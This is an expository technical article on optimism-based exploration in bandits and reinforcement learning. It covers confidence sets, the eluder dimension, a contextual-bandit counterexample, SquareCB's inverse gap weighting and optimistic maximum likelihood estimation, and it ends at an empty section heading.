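# When optimism helps and when it fails in interactive decision making with general model classes

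## The decision problem and two meanings of optimism

Interactive decision making is the study of learners that have to act in order to learn. A doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment she prescribed, but not what the other treatments would have done. A website recommending articles and a robot crossing a room face the same problem. The learner has to balance earning reward with what it already knows (exploitation) against gathering data about what it doesn't know (exploration). Optimism is one standard way to do this. When the learner is unsure how good a decision is, it assumes the decision is as good as the evidence allows. Optimism works very well on some classes of problems and badly on others, and researchers use the word for two techniques that behave differently.

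### The protocol

In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) set out a protocol that covers most problems of this kind and named it Decision Making with Structured Observations. In each round t of T, the learner chooses a distribution p_t over a set of decisions Π and samples a decision π_t from it. The learner then receives a reward r_t and an observation o_t, which includes anything else it gets to see. The environment draws this pair from a distribution M\*(π_t) that depends only on the current decision, not on the round or earlier decisions.

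A *model* is any map from decisions to distributions over rewards and observations, and M\* is the true one. The learner does not know M\*, but it has a *model class* 𝓜, the set of models it considers possible. For example, 𝓜 might contain all models whose reward functions are linear in some known features, or all models that a neural network of a given size can represent. Nearly all the theory assumes *realizability*, which means that M\* is in 𝓜.

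For a model M, write f^M(π) for the mean reward of decision π, and π_M for the decision with the highest mean reward. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Regret* is the expected reward that the learner gives up, over the whole run, compared with always playing the best decision:

Reg = Σ_{t=1..T} E_{π_t ~ p_t} [ f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}) − f^{M\*}(π_t) ]

Since the sum runs over every round, it includes any losses from experimenting. A learner that keeps losing a fixed amount per round has regret proportional to T and has in effect learned nothing. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, for example as √T, so that the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

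In the protocol above, the learner always observes its own reward. This is a special case of the setting in *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization* (2024), where a model consists of a reward function and a separate distribution of observations, so the reward can stay hidden.

### Bandits and reinforcement learning as special cases

In a *multi-armed bandit*, the learner chooses among A decisions and observes only the reward. The class allows any combination of mean rewards, so trying one decision gives no information about the others. A *structured bandit* has the same feedback, but the class restricts how the mean rewards of different decisions are related. For example, if each decision is a vector and the mean reward is linear in it, the mean rewards of a few well-chosen decisions determine all the others.

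In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees side information, called the context, before each action. A patient's history is one example. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, fit this into the protocol by making the decision a rule that assigns an action to every possible context. The context then arrives as the observation, after the learner has chosen the rule. This works when the contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

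In *episodic reinforcement learning*, the environment is a Markov decision process with a set of states, a set of actions, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At step h, the learner is in state s_h, takes action a_h, receives reward r_h, and moves to a new state whose distribution depends only on the current state, the action and the step. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state at each step. Each episode is one round of the protocol. The decision is the policy, the reward is the episode's total reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and the observation is the full trajectory of states, actions and rewards.

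One could ignore the trajectory and treat every policy as an arm of a huge bandit. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, though, there are already 2^100 deterministic policies. Learners get around this with *Q-functions*. The optimal Q-function Q\*_h(s,a) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

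Q\*_h(s,a) = E[ r_h + max_{a′} Q\*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a′) | s_h = s, a_h = a ]

A learner that knows Q\* can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation can also be computed for a candidate function Q that may be wrong, which is called a *Bellman backup*. The difference between the candidate and its backup is the *Bellman residual*, which measures how far the candidate is from satisfying the equation.

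### Why fitting the data and acting on the fit can fail

The default method in supervised learning is to fit the data as well as possible and use the fit. In an interactive problem, the same method can fail permanently. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two decisions. Decision 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Decision 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher by 1/4. A greedy learner tries each decision once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far.

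With probability 1/4, the single trial of decision 2 gives a reward of 0. Its average is then 0, while the average of decision 1 is 1/2, so the learner never plays decision 2 again and never collects the data that could correct the mistake. An unlucky run after a good start has the same effect. If ties go to decision 2, the probability that its average ever drops below 1/2 is 1/3, including both cases. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that abandons decision 2 early loses about 2,500 units of reward.

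The crudest fix is to play a random decision in a small share ε of the rounds. This method, called ε-greedy, does learn, but it keeps testing decisions long after the data have ruled them out. With a well-chosen ε, its regret is of order A^{1/3}T^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best achievable order is √(AT). In reinforcement learning, it can perform far worse. For example, a learner might face a chain of H steps, where at each step one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the episode. If the only reward is at the end of the chain, random play reaches it with probability 2^{−H}, which is about one in a billion for H = 30.

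### Optimism, posterior sampling and information-seeking

An optimistic learner keeps a *confidence set* of models that fit the data well, chosen so that the set contains the true model with high probability. It finds the model in the set that predicts the highest reward and plays that model's best decision. In the two-armed example, one payoff of 0 from decision 2 leaves its mean almost entirely uncertain, so the learner tries it again. Either the prediction is roughly right and the reward is good, or the shortfall removes models from the set. How long these shortfalls can continue depends on the model class, and the eluder dimension is one measure of this.

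*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, starts from a prior distribution over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each round, the learner draws one model from the updated distribution and plays that model's best decision. The probability of playing a decision therefore equals the current probability that it is best, so after a poor first result the learner plays decision 2 less often but can still choose it. For the multi-armed bandit, Foster and Rakhlin show that regret averaged over the prior is at most √(AT log A). The proof assumes that the true model is drawn from the learner's prior. They add that this Bayesian argument extends to much richer problems, while the corresponding argument for a fixed unknown model covers only simple variants of the bandit.

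Both of these methods play only decisions that are best under some model. Yet a decision can be worth taking just for the information it provides, as with a diagnostic test, which doesn't treat the patient. Information-seeking methods weigh the reward a decision is likely to lose against how much its outcome would narrow down the models. One example, the Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm of Foster and colleagues, chooses a distribution over decisions by solving a min-max problem whose value is the Decision-Estimation Coefficient. When that value is small, every round yields either low regret or useful information.

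### Optimism in the decision rule and optimism in the estimator

The recipe described so far is an *optimistic decision rule*, meaning that it uses optimism to choose the decision. It finds the most promising plausible model and plays that model's best decision. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms for bandits work this way.

*Optimistic estimation* instead applies optimism when estimating the model. Foster, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, build on a technique they credit to Zhang (2022). The learner scores each model by its fit to past data plus a bonus that grows with f^M(π_M), the best value achievable under that model. The output is a distribution over models that leans towards those with high value. A separate rule then turns this distribution into a decision. Zhang used posterior sampling for that step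 in contextual bandits, and Foster, Golowich and colleagues use a version of Estimation-to-Decisions.

Suppose two models fit the data equally well. Under the first, the best decision is A, worth 0.5. Under the second, it is B, worth 0.9. An optimistic decision rule plays B. An optimistic estimator instead shifts the weights from even to, say, 60 per cent on the second model. The decision then depends on the rule that receives those weights, which might play A, B, or some decision C that is best under neither model but whose outcome distinguishes them.

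So a problem class where the optimistic decision rule fails is not by itself evidence against optimistic estimation, since the estimator may be paired with a rule that would play C. Likewise, a theorem about what the bonus adds to an estimator does not settle anything about UCB. People often quote results about one as if they applied to the other, partly because both are called "optimism".

### Squared error, Hellinger distance and what the learner estimates

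Any method that estimates models needs a measure of how wrong an estimate is at a given decision. The literature calls such a measure a *divergence*. For bandits the usual choice is *squared error*, which compares only mean rewards:

D_sq^π(M, M′) = ( f^M(π) − f^{M′}(π) )²

When the observation carries information of its own, as a trajectory does, means are not enough. *Squared Hellinger distance* compares the full distributions of rewards and observations. For distributions P and Q over finitely many outcomes, with probabilities p(z) and q(z), it is

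D_H²(P, Q) = Σ_z ( √p(z) − √q(z) )²

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It equals 0 when the distributions coincide and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Both measures are symmetric: swapping the two models changes nothing.

For two coins that give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 3/4, the measures nearly agree, at 0.0625 for squared error and about 0.068 for squared Hellinger distance. They differ greatly in a bandit that Foster and Rakhlin describe, where every decision but one gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1/2, and the remaining decision gives 0 or 1 with mean 3/4. The squared error between the two kinds of decision is still 0.0625, but the squared Hellinger distance is at its maximum of 2, because a normal draw is practically never exactly 0 or 1. A learner that checks whether a reward is exactly 0 or 1 therefore needs to try each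 decision only once, rather than the many times needed to compare averages.

Estimation can be harder under the finer measure. For a finite class, standard estimators keep the total squared Hellinger error over all rounds to about log|𝓜|. The total squared error in mean rewards scales with the logarithm of the number of distinct mean-reward functions, which can be far smaller.

In reinforcement learning, this difference separates two approaches. A *model-based* learner estimates the full dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving between states, and its bounds scale with the size of the model class. A *model-free* learner estimates only value functions such as Q\*, and its bounds should scale with the size of the value class, which can be much smaller because many different dynamics can share one Q\*. Foster and colleagues fit model-free problems into the protocol by letting 𝓜 contain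 every Markov decision process consistent with the given value functions. This recovers the known lower bounds, but their upper bounds are generally tight only for model-based problems, because controlling Hellinger distance requires estimating dynamics the learner may not need. This gap motivated adding optimistic estimation to Estimation-to-Decisions.

Realizability does not guarantee efficient learning under either approach. Foster and Rakhlin report a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues that, for any number of states S and any horizon H, there is a class of only about S models, with two actions, on which every algorithm has regret of order at least min{√(min{S, 2^H}·T), T}. In supervised learning, the bound would depend on the size of such a class only through log S. Efficient learning therefore requires some further structure, and much of the theory consists of proposals for what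 that structure might be.

### Worst-case regret and regret on one instance

*Minimax regret* judges an algorithm by its worst model. Fix T, let an adversary pick the model in 𝓜 on which the algorithm does worst, and ask for the algorithm that keeps this worst regret lowest:

min over algorithms of max over M in 𝓜 of E^M[Reg]

For the multi-armed bandit with A decisions and T rounds, minimax regret is of order √(AT), and UCB attains it up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound uses models that change with T, in which the gap between the best decision and the rest is of order √(A/T). For two decisions and 10,000 rounds, this is around 0.014, just small enough that the learner cannot reliably find the better one in time. Under suitable technical conditions, minimax regret also equals the lowest average regret that a Bayesian learner can achieve under the least favourable prior.

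*Instance-dependent* regret is the regret on one fixed model as T grows. Let Δ(π) = f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) be the gap of decision π. UCB has regret of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ(π) over the suboptimal decisions. In the two-armed example, where the gap is 1/4, this is about 37 after 10,000 rounds and 55 after a million, ignoring constants. The worst-case expression √(AT) is about 141 and 1,414 for the same numbers of rounds.

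*Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (2023) extends this second standard to the general protocol, for models with a unique best decision. The standard compares algorithms by the factor multiplying log T in their regret. This comparison makes sense only among algorithms that achieve low regret on every model in the class, since one that always plays decision 1 has no regret whenever decision 1 is best. An algorithm can be close to optimal by the worst-case standard and still have a needlessly large factor on a fixed instance. Foster and Rakhlin cite a result of Lattimore and Szepesvári that optimism has this defect even in linear bandits with finitely many decisions.

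## How optimism over a confidence set bounds regret

The case for the optimistic decision rule rests on one short inequality. Suppose that the confidence set in round t contains the true model M\*. Let M_t be the most promising model in the set, and π_t its best decision, which the learner plays. Since M\* was also in the set, the best value under M_t is at least the true best value, and so

f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}) − f^{M\*}(π_t) ≤ f^{M_t}(π_t) − f^{M\*}(π_t)

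The left side is the regret of round t. The right side is the difference between the mean rewards that two models in the set assign to π_t, the decision the learner played. It is at most the *width* of the set at π_t, which is the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards that any models in the set assign to that decision. If these mean rewards all lie between 0.4 and 0.7, the learner's regret in that round is at most 0.3, even if it has no information about any other decision.

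Regret over T rounds is at most the sum of the confidence set's widths at the decisions played. The same reasoning works in episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many states. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) bounds regret there by the confidence bonuses at the states and actions visited, plus a term for chance fluctuations. How fast the widths shrink depends on the model class and does not follow from the inequality.

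### Confidence sets from least squares

In a bandit only mean rewards matter, so let 𝓕 be the set of mean-reward functions f^M for M in 𝓜, and let f\* be the true one. With few arms, the learner can average each arm's rewards and put an interval around the average, but in a large class it may never play the same decision twice, so it can't estimate each mean this way.

The way around this, which Foster and Rakhlin take from Russo and Van Roy, starts from the fact that an average is the number with the smallest total squared error. For an arm with n observed rewards, the interval "average ± β/√n" contains exactly those numbers whose total squared error exceeds the minimum by at most β². This second description makes sense for any class. Write L_t(f) = Σ_{i<t} (f(π_i) − r_i)² for the squared error of f on the data before round t, and define

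𝓕_t = { f ∈ 𝓕 : L_t(f) ≤ min_{g∈𝓕} L_t(g) + β² }, with β² = 8 log(|𝓕|/δ)

The *generalized UCB* algorithm computes the upper bound f̄_t(π) = max_{f∈𝓕_t} f(π) for each decision and plays the decision where it is highest.

The value of β² comes from comparing each f with f\*. In any round, the squared error of f minus that of f\* has expected value (f(π_t) − f\*(π_t))², because the noise in the reward cancels on average. Its variance is at most four times that expected value. A concentration inequality for dependent data (Freedman's) then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class and every t,

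½ Σ_{i<t} (f(π_i) − f\*(π_i))² ≤ L_t(f) − L_t(f\*) + 8 log(|𝓕|/δ)

This bound holds however the learner chose its decisions. Its left side can't be negative, so the squared error of f\* never exceeds the minimum by more than β², and f\* never leaves the set. The bound also implies that every f in the set satisfies Σ_{i<t} (f(π_i) − f\*(π_i))² ≤ 4β². For 10,000 functions and δ = 0.01, β² is about 110.

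Every function still in the confidence set is therefore close to the true function at the decisions already played. But the regret bound requires these functions to agree at the *next* decision, which closeness at past decisions does not guarantee.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension to measure how badly it can fail to carry over. Fix a scale α > 0 and a true function f\*. Take the longest sequence of decisions π_1, …, π_m such that for each i, some f_i in 𝓕 satisfies both

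|f_i(π_i) − f\*(π_i)| > α and Σ_{j<i} (f_i(π_j) − f\*(π_j))² ≤ α²

So f_i fits the truth on all earlier decisions in the sequence but is wrong by more than α at the new one. The *eluder dimension* dim(𝓕, α) is the length of the longest such sequence, over all f\* in 𝓕 and all scales of at least α. The original definition compares any two functions in the class, rather than one function with f\*. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, point out that the version above is never larger and is enough for the known applications.

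Threshold functions are a first example. The decisions are 1, …, n, f_i(x) equals 1 when x ≥ i and 0 otherwise, and the true function is 0 everywhere. A learner that plays 1, 2, 3, … sees only zeros, but before each new decision k, the function f_k still fits the data and predicts a reward of 1 at k, so the learner is surprised n times. A learner that plays n first rules out every f_i in one round, because they all predict 1 there. The dimension is n because its definition takes the worst order, regardless of the order a given algorithm would follow.

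Li and colleagues showed that, for functions with only two values, the dimension can be large only if the class contains a long threshold pattern like this one or a large *star*, a collection of functions that each differ from a base function at one point, with a different point for each function. If every threshold pattern and star in the class has size at most m, the dimension is at most 4^m.

### From surprises to a regret bound

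Let d = dim(𝓕, α). A counting argument shows that there are at most (4β²/α² + 1)·d rounds in which some surviving function overestimates the played decision by more than α.

A group of earlier decisions *settles* π_t if every function whose total squared error on the group is at most α² is also within α of the truth at π_t. Suppose a surviving function f is wrong by more than α at π_t. Then f has total squared error above α² on every group that settles π_t. Its total squared error over all earlier decisions is at most 4β², so at most 4β²/α² disjoint groups can settle π_t.

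We sort the k decisions at which such an error occurred, in order, into ⌊k/d⌋ groups, putting each decision into a group that doesn't settle it, if one exists. Each group is then a sequence from the definition of the eluder dimension, so it holds at most d decisions. Since there are k decisions to place, all ⌊k/d⌋ groups must settle at least one of them. Hence ⌊k/d⌋ ≤ 4β²/α², which bounds the number of errors.

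Since the count holds at every scale, it also limits the widths one by one. When the overestimates are in decreasing order, the k-th largest is at most β√(5d/k), as long as it exceeds a cutoff α, with d now the dimension at that cutoff. Overestimates below the cutoff add at most αT in total. Adding up 1/√k for k = 1, …, T gives at most 2√T, and with α = 1/√T the result is

Reg ≤ C · √( dim(𝓕, 1/√T) · T · log(|𝓕|/δ) )

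with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of decisions doesn't appear. The constant C from this proof is about 13, so the guarantee takes a while to mean anything. With dimension 10, 10,000 functions and δ = 0.01, it stays above the trivial bound of T for roughly the first 22,000 rounds.

### Classes where the bound is small, and one where it is exponential

With A arms, the dimension is at most A, because a function that is accurate at an arm is still accurate there the next time. For a finite class, the bound is of order √(A·T·log|𝓕|). If the class allows every combination of means, we can approximate it with a grid of spacing 1/√T, which makes log|𝓕| about (A/2)·log T. The bound is then of order A√(T log T). This is a factor √A worse than the bound for ordinary UCB, which keeps a separate interval for each arm and so avoids any dependence on the size of the joint class.

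When the mean reward is linear in d features, the dimension is of order d·log(1/α), and Li and colleagues include a proof that it can't be smaller. For the class of all parameter vectors in a unit ball, log|𝓕| is effectively d·log T, so regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many decisions. LinUCB, the standard algorithm for this setting, keeps the matrix Σ_t = I + Σ_{i<t} φ_i φ_iᵀ, where φ_i is the feature vector of the i-th decision. It adds to each decision's estimated reward a bonus proportional to √(φᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ), which is large in directions that past decisions have barely covered. Because there are only d independent directions to cover, the values of φᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ at the decisions played add up to at most 2d·log(1 + T/d) over a whole run. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 138, or 0.014 per round.

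Generalized linear models pass the linear score through an increasing function σ. If the slope of σ stays between μ and L, the regret bound is larger than in the linear case by a factor of L/μ. For the logistic function, this factor is about 1.3 when scores lie between −1 and 1, but about 38 when they lie between −5 and 5, because the curve is nearly flat at the ends of the wider range.

The eluder dimension can be small even for function classes that can't be written as generalized linear models with few features. Li and colleagues showed this with parities, functions that multiply together some subset of d coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. Their eluder dimension is at most d, but representing them as a linear score passed through a non-decreasing function of slope at most 1 takes at least 2^{d/2} − 1 features. For d = 20, the eluder dimension is at most 20, while the representation needs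 at least 1,023 features.

They also showed that a seemingly small change to a linear model can make the dimension exponential in d. A single ReLU neuron outputs max{⟨θ,x⟩ + b, 0}, so it can be 0 everywhere except in a small cap around one direction. Exponentially many such caps fit on a sphere without overlap, and no decision outside a cap reveals the reward inside it. With ‖θ‖² + b² at most 4, the dimension is at least (1/(2α))^{d/2}, which is about 10^14 for α = 0.02 and d = 20.

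A large eluder dimension makes the upper bound useless, but the problem isn't necessarily hard. Foster and Rakhlin note that a different algorithm does better on the ReLU class. Researchers still use the eluder dimension. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026), on logarithmic regret for optimism and posterior sampling, uses it alongside a squared eluder coefficient that directly measures accumulated squared uncertainty.

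### A contextual bandit where optimism explores too much

In a contextual bandit, the environment partly determines where the learner must predict next. In each round t, the learner sees a context x_t and then chooses one of A actions, with mean reward f(x, a). The confidence sets and the width inequality carry over, with the pair (x_t, a_t) in place of π_t. A doctor may never see the same medical history twice, so a useful bound should grow with log|𝓕|, as in supervised learning, and not with the number of contexts.

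The optimistic rule doesn't achieve this. Foster, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles*, proved it with a class of N + 1 functions on N contexts and two actions, one good and one bad. Under the true function f\*, the good action pays 1 − ε in every context and the bad one pays 0, without noise. For each context x_i there is one further function f_i. It agrees with f\* everywhere except at x_i, where it gives 0 to the good action and 1 to the bad one. (The version in Foster and Rakhlin's monograph has the good action pay 1/2.)

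Suppose x_i comes up for the first time. Observations from other contexts don't distinguish f_i from f\*, so both are in the confidence set. The upper bound is 1 for the bad action, because of f_i, and 1 − ε for the good action, because of f\*. The learner therefore plays the bad action and gets 0. This removes at most f_i from the set. Every other f_j whose context hasn't come up yet remains, so the same thing happens at the next new context.

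With N = T = 10,000 contexts in sequence and ε = 0.1, the learner plays the bad action in every round and incurs regret of 9,000, even though log|𝓕| is only log 10,001, or about 9.2. Random contexts hardly help. About 6,321 distinct contexts appear in 10,000 uniform draws, so even a learner that drops a function at its first error incurs regret of about 5,700. With the theory's β² of about 110, the learner does even worse, because it must receive 0 from the bad action 111 times *in the same context* before f_i leaves the set.

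This is consistent with the eluder bound. The functions f_i form a star around f\*, each differing from it at one context, so the eluder dimension is N and the bound exceeds T.

None of this exploration was necessary, because the good action tests f_i as well: f_i predicts that it pays 0 at x_i. A learner that plays the good action until it pays 0, and only then switches to the bad action in that context, loses at most 1 over the whole run, whichever function in the class is true. The optimistic learner fails by exploring too much. At every new context it goes after a reward that one function out of thousands allows and that is never there. (Optimistic learners can also explore too little, but that takes classes of another kind, in which the informative decisions pay badly.)

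In this example, it matters that the rule considers only whether a reward is possible, not how likely it is. Posterior (Thompson) sampling with a uniform prior gives f_i a small probability at each new context, so it would play the bad action only about 9 times in expectation. But Foster and Rakhlin (2020) state in *Beyond UCB* that without strong assumptions on the class, both generalized UCB and Thompson sampling can have regret of order |𝓕|.

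### How often real problems look like this

The 2018 paper calls the example "rather pathological". Its main subject is RegCB, a pair of algorithms built on least-squares confidence sets. One is optimistic, and the other chooses at random among the actions that might still be best. Both fail on the example, since at a new context either action might be best. But both did well in tests on 18 datasets, made from two web-search ranking collections and eight standard classification problems with and without added noise. With boosted decision trees as the function class, they beat ε-greedy and an established classification-based method in aggregate. They sometimes lost to a bootstrap method, though they were almost always within 20 per cent of the best.

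Foster and colleagues also measured the confidence widths directly. For the optimistic variant, the widths shrank roughly as T^{−1/3} on a letter-recognition dataset, and as T^{−1/2} on its noisy version and on a Yahoo ranking dataset. The star class rules out this behaviour. However, they tried eight settings of the confidence parameter on each dataset and reported the best, so the experiments support optimism with a well-chosen confidence set more than they support the theory's β².

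They also gave a condition that separates the two situations when contexts are random. It holds when no function with a small average error, over random contexts and uniformly random actions, has a much larger error at any single context-action pair. The ratio of the largest squared error to the average squared error is the *surprise bound*, and their regret bound for the optimistic variant grows with it. In the example, f_i has a squared error of 1 at (x_i, bad) and an average of about 0.9/N, so the ratio is about 1.1N. A class of smooth functions on well-spread contexts could have a far smaller ratio, but a user rarely knows the ratio in advance.

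### SquareCB and inverse gap weighting

*Beyond UCB* removes the dependence on such conditions by giving up confidence sets altogether. Its algorithm, SquareCB, needs only an *online regression oracle*: any method that produces an estimate f̂_t from past data before each round, and whose total squared error

Est = Σ_t E_{a~p_t} [ (f̂_t(x_t, a) − f\*(x_t, a))² ]

stays small. The error counts only at the actions the learner is likely to play. For a finite class, a weighted average of all the functions, with weights that fall exponentially in past squared error, keeps Est of order log|𝓕|.

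The remaining question is how to choose actions from f̂_t. Even ε-greedy gives regret of order A^{1/3}·T^{2/3}·(log|𝓕|)^{1/3} for every finite class. SquareCB improves on this with *inverse gap weighting*, a rule that Abe and Long had proposed in 1999 for linear problems. Let â be the action with the highest estimate in the current context. The learner plays action a with probability

p(a) = 1 / ( λ + 2γ·( f̂(â) − f̂(a) ) )

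where λ, between 1 and A, makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action that looks much worse than â gets little probability, though never none. A larger γ means less exploration.

This formula guarantees, for *any* estimate f̂ and any true f\*, that

expected regret in the round ≤ A/γ + γ · E_{a~p}[ (f̂(a) − f\*(a))² ]

The proof splits the regret into three parts. The first is what the learner would lose by exploring if f̂ were correct. Each action other than â contributes its gap times its probability, which is at most 1/(2γ), so this part is at most (A − 1)/(2γ). The second is the error of f̂ at the actions played, which is at most 1/(2γ) plus γ/2 times the expected squared error.

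The third part is the amount by which the true best value exceeds f̂(â). It can be large because the learner may rarely play the true best action a\* and so learn little about it. Write e for the amount by which f̂ underestimates a\*, and g for the estimated gap between â and a\*. The third part equals e − g. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, e is at most (γ/2)·p(a\*)·e² + 1/(2γ·p(a\*)). The first term is again at most γ/2 times the expected squared error. The second, by the definition of p, equals λ/(2γ) + g. Subtracting g leaves λ/(2γ), which is at most A/(2γ). A lower estimate of a\* makes the learner play it less often, which raises the bound on e, but g grows by the same amount and offsets the increase.

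Over T rounds, this adds up to AT/γ + γ·Est. With γ = √(AT/Est) the total is 2√(AT·Est), which is of order √(A·T·log|𝓕|) for a finite class. No structural assumption on 𝓕 is needed, and the contexts can arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks. The regression method in *Beyond UCB* has squared-loss regret of at most 2 log|𝓕|, which limits the expected value of Est to the same amount. With A = 2, N = T and ε = 0.1, the example then gives these figures:

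| N = T | Regret of the optimistic rule | √(A·T·log\|𝓕\|) | SquareCB's bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 429 | 1,214 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 5,257 | 14,868 |

*Beyond UCB* gives a bound for a single run that has larger constants than the bound for the average. For N = T = 10,000 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the single-run bound is about 5,000.

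SquareCB does much better on this example than its bound guarantees. At a new context, the weighted average is close to 0 for the bad action and close to 0.9 for the good one. With γ = 33, the learner plays the bad action with probability about 1/60 and loses about 150 over 10,000 rounds. The learner still explores more than necessary, since a total loss of 1 was possible. One eccentric function among 10,001 barely changes the average, even though it alone determines the maximum that optimism uses.

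SquareCB is widely used. Foster and Rakhlin list software that includes it, such as Meta's Pearl library and Vowpal Wabbit, the engine behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and cite deployments at Uber, Adyen and Expedia. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) extends the method to problems with constraints. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends it to learners that choose several items at once, and its bound reduces to √(A·T·log|𝓕|) when the learner chooses only one.

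Optimism keeps one advantage when the best action beats the others by a fixed gap. The regret of generalized UCB and Thompson sampling then grows only logarithmically in T, although the factor in front can be as large as |𝓕|. Foster and Rakhlin proved in the 2020 paper that, for general classes, any algorithm whose regret grows only polylogarithmically with |𝓕| must have regret of order √T on some instances with a constant gap.

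SquareCB is also limited by the factor A in its bound, which makes the bound useless when the decisions are, for example, all possible dosages of a drug. LinUCB has no such factor, because linearity lets it learn about one decision from another. The monograph uses a small class to show that some dependence on the structure of the decisions is unavoidable. The class has A decisions and A functions, and the i-th function gives 1 to decision i and 1/2 to all others. Although log|𝓕| is only log A, every algorithm has regret of order min{A, T}, because it can find the best decision only by trying it. Estimation-to-Decisions handles large decision sets by replacing inverse gap weighting with a distribution computed for each class.

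## Optimistic model fitting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner sees a whole trajectory each episode, not just a reward, so it can compute how probable that trajectory is under each candidate model. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, used this to build optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE). They designed the algorithm for problems with hidden states, but it applies to any class of models that assign probabilities to trajectories.

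### The algorithm

Let P_M^π(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when the learner follows policy π and M is the true model. The log-likelihood of M before round t is L_t(M) = Σ_{i<t} log P_M^{π_i}(τ_i). Each round of OMLE has three steps:

1. Keep every model whose log-likelihood is within β of the best in the class.
2. Among the remaining models, find the model M_t and policy π_t with the highest predicted value f^{M_t}(π_t).
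3. Run π_t for one episode and add the trajectory τ_t to the data.

With β = 0, only the models that fit best would remain. A model gets no credit in step 1 for promising high rewards. Optimism enters in step 2, so OMLE is an optimistic decision rule and not an optimistic estimator. (Step 2 is computationally intractable in general.)

### How likelihood replaces squared error

The threshold β has to be large enough that the true model M\* always stays in the set. For any other model M, the ratio P_M(τ)/P_{M\*}(τ) has mean at most 1 when τ comes from M\*, because the factor P_{M\*}(τ) cancels and leaves a sum of probabilities under M. The product of these ratios over all past episodes also has mean at most 1, even though the learner uses earlier data to choose each policy. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this product ever exceeds |𝓜|/δ is at most δ/|𝓜|. A union bound over the models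 then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's log-likelihood ever exceeds that of M\* by more than log(|𝓜|/δ), so β = log(|𝓜|/δ) is enough. For 10,000 models and δ = 0.01, this is about 13.8.

The square root of the same ratio shows what the surviving models have in common. Its mean is Σ_τ √(P_M(τ)·P_{M\*}(τ)), which equals 1 − D_H²/2, so a model loses likelihood on average whenever it predicts the wrong distribution of trajectories. Repeating the argument above with square roots gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every M and t,

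Σ_{i<t} D_H²( M(π_i), M\*(π_i) ) ≤ L_t(M\*) − L_t(M) + 2 log(|𝓜|/δ)

For a model in the confidence set, the right side is at most 3β. If the squared Hellinger distance between M and M\* under some policy is about 0.068, as it was for the two coins compared earlier, M can stay in the confidence set for at most about 608 runs of that policy.

Infinite model classes need a covering number in place of |𝓜|. For problems with S hidden states, A actions, O observations and H steps, Liu, Chung and colleagues set β to a constant times H(S²A + SO)·log(SAOHT) + log(T/δ), which is roughly the number of unknown probabilities times a logarithm. With S = 10, A = 4, O = 20, H = 10 and T = 100,000, β is about 123,000 even if the constant is 1. The total squared Hellinger error over 100,000 episodes can't exceed 200,000 for any model, so a limit of 3β doesn't yet rule out any model.

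### From past policies to the next one

The optimism inequality bounds the regret of round t by f^{M_t}(π_t) − f^{M\*}(π_t). An episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, so this difference is at most the total variation distance D_TV between the trajectory distributions of π_t under M_t and M\*, which is at most the Hellinger distance between them. D_TV is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. The likelihood argument shows that M_t is accurate on π_1, …, π_{t−1}, but regret depends on its accuracy on π_t.

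Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*, isolate what is missing as a condition on the problem. In the simplest case, where the learner runs only the optimistic policies, the condition requires a number d with the following property:

if Σ_{i<t} D_TV²( M_t(π_i), M\*(π_i) ) ≤ Δ for every t, then Σ_t D_TV( M_t(π_t), M\*(π_t) ) is of order √(dΔT)

With Δ = 3β, regret is of order √(dβT). The number d plays the role that the eluder dimension played for bandits, except that a decision is now a whole policy and an error is a distance between trajectory distributions. *A Note on Recent Advances in RL with General Function Approximation* describes a closely related quantity, the generalized eluder coefficient of Zhong and colleagues, which applies to value functions as well as models.

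A model class with a small log|𝓜| can still have a large d. For example, a lock might open only if the learner takes the right action at each of H − 1 steps, with no feedback until the end. With two actions and H = 30, there are 2^29 possible codes, or about 537 million, but log|𝓜| is only about 20. Every untried code is consistent with all the failures so far and predicts a reward of 1 for its own policy, so the optimistic learner needs about 268 million episodes on average to find the right one. Optimism does not cause this difficulty, because no other algorithm can do better on this problem.

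### Bilinear classes

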